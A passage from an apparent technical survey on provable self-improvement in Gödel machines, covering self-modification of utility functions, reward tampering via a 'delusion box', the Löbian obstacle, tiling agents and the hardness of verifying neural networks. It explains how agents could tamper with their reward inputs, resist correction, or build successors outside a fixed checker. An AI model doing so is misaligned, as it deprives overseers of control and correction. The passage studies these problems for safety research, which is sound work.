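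Suppose the program now averages a reward of 0.5 per step, and would average only 0.1 after the change because it would no longer try to win. Suppose also that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a constant reward of r is worth r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r in total. The three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would then compare these values:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value without the change | Value with the change |
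|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at that time | Makes no difference here | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have at that time | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, while the ignorant agent sees no difference and may make it by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. The Gödel machine's target theorem has the realistic form, since it uses the present utility function on both sides and accounts for what the new program would do.

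The proof assumes that the environment does not respond to the agent's modifications, which excludes cases like the offer of 1,000. It also assumes that the initial utility function captures what people want. If it does not, a realistic agent will resist correction, because being corrected lowers utility as measured by its current function. For the same reason, an agent meant to learn its values gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety offers little reassurance if the original utility function is bad.

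*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes a version of the Gödel machine in which the axioms and the utility function come from outside as read-only data. This would prevent the machine from editing the utility function, but the function could still be wrong, and the machine might be able to tamper with the numbers that go into it.

### Tampering with the reward signal

The chess program could leave its utility function intact and alter the chess software to always report a win. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled this kind of tampering with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another.

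Suppose an agent maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 and assigns probability P to the existence of such a box. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least P per step, because a working box can always show the maximum reward. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P · r + (1 − P), where r is the average reward it would earn without using the box in a world that has one. Trying to use the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, the agent will try to use the box by the time it is two-thirds certain that the box exists, and exploring the world can make it more certain than that.

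Ring and Orseau argued that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent with a fixed goal would show itself the observations that count as success, and an agent that earns utility by predicting its inputs would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because the box hides the world the agent is trying to learn about. They gave arguments for these results but did not prove all of them rigorously. They also considered environments that can alter the agent's code, where, under certain conditions, the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

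Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent this. Schmidhuber's standard utility function adds up reward inputs, so if the machine can hold its reward input at 1 forever, the target theorem for doing so may be true and provable. A rewrite cannot directly change the memory that holds the inputs, but a robot with arms could reach the sensor or the cable.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his examples, the agent earns utility by matching a hidden on/off variable, which it must infer from two visible ones. The agent could overwrite what it sees, but it chooses not to because its guesses about the hidden variable would become less accurate. Hibbard showed this for small examples, not for agents in general, and noted that the result depends on the world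 being partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe the world.

Hibbard's method works best when the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, because they can then write the utility function in terms of a ready-made model. In the physical world the agent has to learn its model, so the designers must describe what they care about before the model exists. Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its learned model. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching, and if it finds the wrong match, it will optimize the wrong thing. If the designers know nothing about the environment, they cannot write such a function.

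### How much damage small errors do

A slightly wrong objective need not lead to disaster. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) extended the model of Everitt and colleagues to agents with various imperfections and calculated how much value they could lose in the worst case. Suppose again that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so an agent can earn at most 10. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.2. If its beliefs about the world are off by at most 0.01, the worst-case loss is about 1.65. In both cases, the ability to self-modify does not make the loss grow over time.

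The loss can grow exponentially if the agent has the right goal and beliefs but does not always choose the best action. Suppose it accepts any choice within 0.01 of the best. At step t, the worst-case loss is 0.01/0.9ᵗ⁻¹, which passes 1 at step 45 and reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, the agent discounts a loss of 1 at step 45 to less than 0.01, so it may accept a rewrite that causes that loss.

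This result is an argument for requiring proofs. A true target theorem leaves no such margin, because the rewrite has to be better than carrying on according to the machine's full calculation. The reassuring result about wrong goals and beliefs is less relevant to a Gödel machine, since it applies to small errors. The axiom about the petrol depot is a large error, because it makes the robot certain of something that never happens.

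### Tasks without a specification

In Necula's kind of proof, the specification for the array program was 0 ≤ i < n. An image classifier might take 150,528 numbers as input, three colour values for each pixel of a 224 by 224 picture. To prove that a new version recognizes cats better, a machine would need a formula that is true of exactly those lists of numbers that show a cat. No one has such a formula, or one that identifies helpful answers to a question. People instead have examples, such as labelled pictures and pairs of answers with the better one marked. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that humans cannot adequately describe their values by any set of rules, and that AI systems should learn them statistically.

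Designers can replace the missing formula with something they can formalize. For example, they could define a helpful answer as one that a human rater scores highly, since the score reaches the machine as an input. The machine would then prove theorems about scores, and an answer that fooled the rater would count as helpful. They could also train a second neural network to predict the scores and use its output as the utility function. The network's weights give an exact formula, but that formula includes the network's mistakes. A new version of the machine could then provably raise utility by exploiting those mistakes better.

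The same difficulty arises in systems that do not use proofs. Even a system that can change its own criteria needs a standard of correctness outside them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that searches for better versions of its own evaluators as well as better agents. To keep its criteria from drifting, the system promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against a ground truth that does not depend on any evaluator.

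### Unknown future inputs

Suppose someone did supply a perfect specification. A proof of improvement would still need to say which inputs the system will meet. A model with a single weight w is enough to show why. For an input x it outputs wx, and it should output 1 when x = 1 and 0 when x = 2. No value of w does both, so any choice is a compromise. A training step proposes moving w from 0.5 to 0.3:

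| Input | Correct output | Output at w = 0.5 | Squared error | Output at w = 0.3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| x = 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The change makes the model worse at x = 1 and better at x = 2. If q is the share of future inputs that are x = 1, the average error is

- before the change: 0.25q + 1.00(1 − q) = 1 − 0.75q
- after the change: 0.49q + 0.36(1 − q) = 0.36 + 0.13q

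The second is smaller when 0.88q < 0.64, which means q is below 8/11, or about 73%. So the change is an improvement if 60% of future inputs are x = 1 and a mistake if 80% are. This share is a fact about the world that can't be learned by inspecting w. For a language model, the inputs are all the texts that users will send it, and its developers know the distribution of those texts only through samples.

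### Uncertainty as an axiom

Schmidhuber anticipated the objection that formal proof makes little sense in an uncertain world. *Gödel Machines* answers that the probability axioms and the expected value in the utility function account for the uncertainty. Researchers already prove theorems about methods that work in uncertain environments. All precise assumptions about the environment can become axioms, and Schmidhuber remarks that "otherwise we could not write scientific papers about them".

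This works for the one-weight model. Suppose the machine has seen 100 inputs, 70 of which were x = 1. Its axioms are that each input is x = 1 with the same unknown probability q, independently of the others, and that all values of q were equally likely at the start. Probability theory then gives an expected value for q of 71/102, or about 0.696, which is below the threshold of 0.727. The machine can prove that moving w to 0.3 lowers the expected error from about 0.478 to 0.450.

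Suppose another designer starts with a stronger belief that x = 1 is common, equivalent to having already seen 22 inputs, 20 of them with x = 1. After the same 100 observations, the expected value of q is 90/122, about 0.738, and the machine can prove that the change raises the expected error. Both proofs are valid. The axioms express the uncertainty as a number, but which side of the threshold that number falls on depends here on the designer's initial beliefs.

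More data would settle this disagreement. If 7,000 of 10,000 inputs were x = 1, both designers would estimate q at about 0.70, and both machines would accept the change. But no amount of past data can prove that future inputs will have the same mix. If the model gains a new group of users and q rises to 0.8, the average error will be 0.464 with the new weight, compared with 0.4 with the old one. The designers could allow q to drift, but then they would need an axiom about how fast it drifts.

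A self-modifying system also needs axioms about how it chose the rewrite. If it tries 1,000 useless rewrites, and each has a one in a hundred chance of looking good on the test data by luck, about ten will look good. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) similarly argues that when a learner can keep enlarging the set of models it chooses from, a better score on held-out data is not enough to justify an edit unless that set stays bounded relative to the amount of data. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that edits which raise utility now can damage the system's ability to learn from later data. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace proofs of higher utility with statistical evidence because they consider such proofs too difficult to obtain from noisy observations.

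In his 2015 book, Hibbard concludes that for agents based on proof "logical certainty is an illusion". Any proof about the environment rests on assumed prior probabilities, including the probability that the machine's own memory is reliable, so he considers such a proof no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The case of the two designers with opposite proofs shows he is right that such proofs depend on assumptions. But a proof, unlike an ordinary calculation, rules out mistakes between the assumptions and the conclusion, and it leaves an explicit list of assumptions that people can dispute. Hibbard also objects that logical reasoning is too inefficient for intelligent behaviour. Faster provers would weaken this objection, but they would not correct a wrong prior.

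Hibbard would rather estimate the probability that a system will violate its designers' intentions, and look for ways to reduce it. He also wants designers to test a system in a simulated world before letting it act in the real one. These methods avoid the search for proofs, but an estimated probability of failure also depends on assumptions about future inputs, and a simulation can include only situations that its model of the world allows.

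## Whether a proof-based system can trust its successor

Even with true axioms and a faultless utility function, a machine would face a purely logical problem when considering a successor that also acts only on proofs. It cannot check proofs the successor has not yet found, so it has to prove that anything the successor proves is true. If both use the same axiom system, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a proof.

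### Löb's theorem

Let T be an axiom system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □A stand for the statement "T proves A". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The formula □A → A means that if T proves A, then A is true. Anyone who relies on T believes this for every A, but T can prove it only for those A that T proves. For example, T cannot prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless T proves the conjecture.

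*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof line by line. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A", or in symbols, L ↔ (□L → A). Gödel's methods guarantee that T contains such a sentence. Now assume that T proves □A → A.

1. If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent statement □L → A. It proves □L as well, because confirming a given proof is a mechanical calculation that T can reproduce. Together these give A. So □L → □A, and T can carry out this whole argument itself.
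2. From □L → □A and the assumption □A → A, T derives □L → A.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. T therefore proves □L, and with □L → A it proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is 0 = 1. The claim "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1.

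### An agent that checks suggestions

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle for self-modifying AI. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares derived the obstacle for a simple design called a suggester-verifier agent.

The agent receives an observation o and chooses an action. Its fallback policy gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, looks for something better. It may be clever and unreliable, because the agent follows a suggestion a only if it comes with a valid proof in T of

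EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action)

where EU is expected utility. Otherwise the agent takes the fallback action. An action can include replacing the agent's own code, so self-modification needs no separate rules. If T's theorems are true, the agent never does worse than its fallback policy.

Suppose that doing nothing is worth 5, and that the suggester proposes installing a successor of the same design. The successor will then see one of two observations with equal probability. Its own fallback actions are worth 4 after one of them and 8 after the other, an average of 6. Installing it is therefore worth at least 6, as long as it never does worse than its own fallback. The agent can try to prove this from the successor's code:

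1. Whatever the successor observes, it takes either its fallback action or some action a′ that comes with a proof in T that a′ is at least as good.
2. If it takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as its fallback.
3. If it takes a′, then T proves that a′ is at least as good.
4. Therefore a′ is at least as good.

The move from step 3 to step 4 uses □A → A, where A is the statement that a′ is at least as good as the fallback. Since the agent does not know which a′ the successor will choose, it needs □A → A for every possible action and observation. But if T proves all of these, then by Löb's theorem it also proves every such A. T would then prove that every action, even cutting the power in the middle of a job, is at least as good as the successor's fallback. If T proves □A → A for every statement in its language, including 0 = 1, it is inconsistent.

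With standard axioms such as ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, the argument stops at step 3. The agent does nothing and gets 5, although installing the successor is worth at least 6. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

An agent could avoid the general claim by working out each of the successor's choices beforehand, but that would defeat the purpose of building a cleverer successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", which says that a theory of trust between agents must allow for choices that the trusting agent cannot predict.

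### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent the self-trust it lacks can go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, which is worth 1, or wait, which leaves its code and situation unchanged.

If the agent trusts its own future reasoning, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is still fine, in which case the button will get pressed later. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent concludes that waiting is fine now, and it waits. At the next step it accepts the same argument again, so it never presses the button.

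In the formal version, pressing the button is the fallback action, and the target theorem is that waiting is at least as good. An agent whose axioms include □A → A for its own system can prove this. An agent that uses ZFC cannot, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The informal argument doesn't mention formal proof. It requires only that an agent have enough trust in a successor that has the same trust in its own successor, so the paradox may also affect other kinds of reasoning.

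### What this means for a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is close to a suggester-verifier agent with an unusual fallback, which is to keep running as the same Gödel machine when it has no acceptable rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this creates two difficulties. First, a Gödel machine cannot prove that the proofs of a new Gödel machine with the same axioms will be right. The second difficulty arises even for rewrites that contain no prover, because a target theorem compares the new program with continuing to run the old one, which would keep acting on proofs.

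The machine therefore needs an upper limit on what it could achieve by carrying on, but it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they are not, the machine cannot rule out that its searcher would, by luck, use a contradiction to "prove" the target theorem for the best possible rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares infer that the machine can never prove any action strictly better than its fallback. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem does not help, because it concerns rewrites for which the machine has already proved a target theorem.

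Their inference does not hold in every possible case. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left, and its axioms cap the reward at 2 per step. A rewrite takes 10 steps to install and then earns the maximum, so it is worth 990 × 2 = 1,980. Writing and checking any other proof would take at least 20 steps, during which the present solver would earn nothing. Even if the searcher then found a perfect program that needed no installation, continuing the search would be worth at most 980 × 2 = 1,960. The machine can prove this comparison without establishing whether its axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber's example of a machine that stops preparing and starts pressing a lever could be such a case, if pressing earns the maximum reward.

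A machine may also be able to prove the value of a change that does not modify its searcher. Suppose a new version of the solver produces the same outputs at the same times but uses less electricity, and the axioms penalize electricity use. If the machine can show that the searcher will find the same rewrites at the same times, with the same effects, whether or not it makes the change, then the unknown value of those rewrites is the same on both sides of the target theorem. That value cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the electricity saved.

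Improving the searcher itself is harder. A machine might well prove that a new searcher finds the same proofs in half the time, because this is an ordinary fact about two programs. It would still have to prove that the extra speed leads to more reward, and if the axioms are unsound, a faster searcher may only reach harmful rewrites sooner. In a version of the MIRI argument quoted in the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a machine chooses between its present design and one with a very slightly modified proof searcher. The natural reason to choose the new design is that it will make only rewrites it has proved useful, but this again assumes that what it proves is true.

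The obstacle still allows a system to adopt better solvers or programs that stop proving altogether, but it makes it harder to adopt better provers, which recursive self-improvement needs most.

### Weaker successors and restricted statements

A machine can prove that an axiom system weaker than its own is sound. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be ZFC plus axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. All these systems are consistent if ZFC remains consistent after adding the common axiom that a certain very large infinite set exists.

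An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the line reaches T₀, and this argument cannot justify an eighth. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this satisfactory. Designers could instead start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which would last almost 32 years at one rewrite per second. But in Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged counts as rewriting the agent into an identical one. If every decision used up a level, a machine that made a million decisions per second would run out in under 17 minutes. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor.

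Adding an axiom that the whole system, including this axiom, is consistent would make the system inconsistent. The system could then prove its own consistency in one line, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which can prove that the next one's theorems of a certain form are true. The form is "for every number n, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case in finite time. If the environment is computable, an example is "for every number n, the AI has not destroyed the world up to time n". An agent can pass control along this sequence indefinitely.

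The target theorem must have the same form, which is possible if later rewards count for less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. After ten steps, all later rewards can add at most 1/1,024. The agent can therefore replace a comparison of two infinite sums with a claim about all finite stretches. The claim is that, for every m and n, what the rewrite earns in its first m steps, plus the most it could earn later, is at least what the fallback earns in its first n steps. A computer can check each case if the utilities and weights are computable fractions. "Someone will press the button at some time" does not have the required form. These systems are also all sound, so none of them can prove that someone will press a button if nobody ever does.

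This is the most useful of the purely logical results because it preserves soundness and allows an unlimited number of rewrites. However, it requires the agent to know a computable environment, or at least reason as if it did.

### Trust from outside the proof system

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a simpler case, in which a machine may act once it has proved a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same axiom system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can prove that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but it cannot infer A from the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already determine the result. If the proof is too long to check, the machine cannot act.

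Weaver shows that letting the machine act on "the system proves A" as well as on A does not cover every case. Suppose the condition for acting is a statement about all numbers, such as "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". The system can prove that it can verify this for each number separately, but it cannot conclude that the statement holds for all numbers, since that would prove its own consistency.

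Weaver's remedy adds a new predicate, "is assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible. It has no axiom that everything assertible is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. It also drops the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) for statements about assertibility. A separate rule lets the machine act on "A is assertible" whenever it could act on A, so it can use its assistant's report without seeing the proof. If the original axioms are sound, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, but if they are merely consistent, it may prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

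A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the first machine must vouch for all the successor's future judgements. Weaver's solution sets a different requirement for each machine in the line. Machine i must prove that success is "assertible to degree κᵢ", meaning assertible that it is assertible, and so on, κᵢ times over. Each κ is one larger than the next, yet the line never ends, which is impossible with ordinary whole numbers. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard one.

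*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem disappears once we recognise that an agent must already believe in its own logic from outside that logic, since otherwise it could not act on any proof. Human mathematicians do trust ZFC in this way, without a proof in ZFC that it is sound, and they extend the same trust to colleagues who use it. For a machine, though, someone has to turn the belief into a rule for accepting rewrites. A rule that accepted any successor with the same standard of proof would also accept waiting in the button example, since the agent that waits keeps the same standard.

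Ahrenbach changes the logic of belief instead. Löb's theorem follows in any logic of belief with four features: the agent can form self-referential sentences, accepts the consequences of its beliefs, believes every theorem of the logic, and, when it believes something, also believes that it believes it. The most widely used logics of knowledge and belief have the last three, so they become inconsistent once they allow self-reference. Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop the last feature, called positive introspection, so their agents can believe something without believing that they believe it.

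That is a plausible description of people, but it helps little with a Gödel machine, where having a proof of A takes the place of believing A. Any system with enough arithmetic to reason about programs can confirm that a given proof is valid, so it has positive introspection about its proofs whether or not its designers want it.

### Probabilities and tiling theorems

Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that this logic has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. Demski and colleagues add that it is not computationally feasible.

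Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable alternative. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. It treats these probabilities as betting odds and improves them so that no simple, fast strategy can exploit them indefinitely. The method handles many kinds of reasoning about itself, but its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is awkward for an agent that bases decisions on them.

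Demski and colleagues use agents of that kind to study what they call tiling. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them in its later self, so the properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no such reason.

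In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, provided that utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Under that condition, every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that does the same things without self-modification. Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying", because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and has no later self to trust.

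In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time and can get trapped. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability 0.9, it expects $4.50 from red and only $1 from green, so it chooses red. Demski and colleagues first rule out such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent will also judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. The agent then has no reason to modify itself, but they object that the proof depends on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

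Their third theorem gets the same conclusion from five narrower assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response cannot be another self-modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a later response is worth the same as making that response without the modification |
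| Faith in Joint Argmax | When the agent knows only that a later response will belong to the best pair, it values its prospects at least as highly as if it knew which response that was |
| Action Coordination | The response that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule |

This agent can trust a later choice without knowing what it will be, as the Vingean Principle requires. But Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They are also unhappy with Faith in Joint Argmax, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

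The theorems also don't fully cover the Gödel machine, because they show that an agent has no reason to change itself, while a Gödel machine is supposed to find changes worth making. They treat two programs with the same behaviour as equally good, so they leave out running time and other use of computing resources. Schmidhuber's simplest examples of useful rewrites depend on these differences.

Later work has tried to relax the assumption about chess-like foresight. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. If the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error falls to zero as the agent learns. This can happen even if the agent keeps making rare mistakes, one of which could be an irreversible rewrite. For example,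 if the error is 1 at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, and 0 at all others, the average over the first million steps is 0.000007.

Learning also requires an agent to try actions it does not yet think are best. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that its argument fails for an agent that explores in this way. Demski and colleagues point out that no agent can learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences in finite time. In *Coherent Care*, Demski says it has been difficult to narrow down ideas for the next tiling theorem to an achievable step.

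### A checker that never changes

Much of the difficulty comes from letting a machine replace its own standard of proof. Designers could instead keep a small proof checker outside the system, as in Necula's proof-carrying code, and forbid any version of the machine from altering it. The machine may then replace its proof searcher any number of times, because the checker verifies each proof regardless of its source. Weaver similarly suggests reducing the second agent to a theorem-proving assistant that may not act, which could mean restricting the parts of the source code that a machine may rewrite.

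Requiring a proof for each version works well for a fixed safety property. Suppose every version must prove that its code reads only inside its array and installs new code only through the checker. Both are facts about that version's own instructions, so the proof does not have to assume that future theorems will be true. Anyone who believes the axioms are sound can then conclude that every later version will also be safe in this sense. The machine does not need to prove that general conclusion, and cannot do so in the same axiom system.

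One reply is that a fixed design may be too restrictive. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving system may eventually choose a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers with no single program in charge. A checker also controls only the code that passes through it. If a machine can write programs on other computers, it can build a successor there, and it has to judge that action by its consequences, as it would any other. A commenter on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* sees this as the source of the problem, because the usual ways of evaluating actions fail when the consequences depend on reasoning at least as powerful as the agent's own. Another commenter warns against leaving the problem for an AI to solve, because a system of roughly human ability might find a makeshift solution that alters its successor's values, and the more capable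 successor might then preserve the altered values perfectly.

These are good reasons to study self-trust, but they are not reasons to reject a fixed checker when designers can enforce it and accept less flexibility. The checker's main limit is that it can only check a proof of the statement it is given. If that statement is a safety property of the code, the Löbian obstacle hardly matters. If it is Schmidhuber's target theorem, the proof must still establish how much reward the machine's future proofs will bring, and a trustworthy checker does not make that easier to prove.

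## Why proofs about learned weights are hard in theory

Someone must still supply the proofs to a fixed checker, and for a change to a network's learned weights this is hard for three reasons. No algorithm can answer every question about what arbitrary programs do. Verifying even one small network can take exponentially long. Trained networks also lack the structure that makes proofs about ordinary programs manageable. Arguments that provable self-improvement is impossible usually rest on the first reason, undecidability, which matters least for a fixed network.

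### Rice's theorem and finite networks

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly answer any non-trivial question about what programs compute for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem covers "Does this program output 0 for every input?" but not "Is this program under 100 lines long?", which is about the program's text rather than its behaviour.

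The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any program outputs 0 for every input. To find out whether program A stops on a given input, you could write a program B that first runs A on that input, ignores the result and then outputs 0. B outputs 0 for every input exactly when A stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

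In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program, a result known as the speed-up theorem. For example, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by another that is exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program needs a billion steps, the second needs about 30, and a third is exponentially faster than the second. A Gödel machine that had to compute such a function would never run out of possible improvements, though it might be unable to prove that they are improvements.

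Schmidhuber argues in *Gödel Machines* that these theorems cause no problems for the machine, because it ignores any rewrite it cannot prove useful. This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, which rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, whereas a Gödel machine needs only a proof about the rewrite it is considering. For example, if A is a program that stops at once, a short proof shows that B always outputs 0. The argument leaves open how many useful rewrites have proofs that a machine could find.

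A network with fixed weights is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. It performs the same limited series of operations on every input and then stops. If the inputs have finite precision, there are only finitely many of them, so an algorithm could decide any question about the outputs by trying every input. Blum's theorem does not apply either, because it allows exceptions for finitely many inputs. But trying every input is impossible in practice. The image classifier takes 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits.

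Undecidability can return when a system applies a network repeatedly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied networks with at most four units per layer whose output becomes their next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a forbidden region. This question is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, because such a network can simulate any computer program. It stores the program's memory in the digits of a few numbers, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3 in base 4. For example, the memory 0, 1, 1 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 0.484375.

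This works only with unlimited precision. A 64-bit number holds at most 32 base-4 digits, so the simulated computer soon runs out of memory. Four such numbers can take at most 2²⁵⁶ combinations of values, after which the network must repeat itself. An AI agent with a fixed amount of storage also has a finite number of states, however long it runs.

### The cost of checking every case

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once you know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and standard methods can check a linear property quickly. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how a verifier can split the problem into these linear cases. But fifty units that can each be on or off have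 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵, and checking them all at a million patterns a second would take about 36 years.

Cleverer methods can skip most patterns, but probably not for every network. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether some input violates the property, and that input is the evidence. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for all ReLU networks would also yield fast methods for thousands of problems in scheduling, logistics and logic. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

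One way to prove hardness is to turn logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each clause has a form such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, builds a network with four ReLUs per clause. Each letter becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. A term such as "A" has the value x, and "not A" has the value 1 − x. Three units subtract ½ from the values of the three terms, and the network multiplies their outputs by ⅔. The fourth unit takes the average of the three values, subtracts ⅓, and counts negatively. For inputs of 0 and 1, this gives:

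| True terms in the clause | Weighted sum of the three units | Output of the fourth unit | Clause's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A clause therefore adds ⅓ if it holds and nothing if it fails. With m clauses, the output reaches m/3 only if all of them hold. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 cannot do better, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. A verifier that proves the output always stays below m/3 also proves that the puzzle has no solution.

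Such a proof can be very long as well as hard to find. One bad input is enough to show that a property fails, but showing that it holds means ruling out every input. Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, then in any proof system some true properties of networks have only extremely long proofs. Proof-carrying code relies on proofs being quick to check, but the time to check a proof grows with its length.

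### Restrictions that do not help, and worst cases

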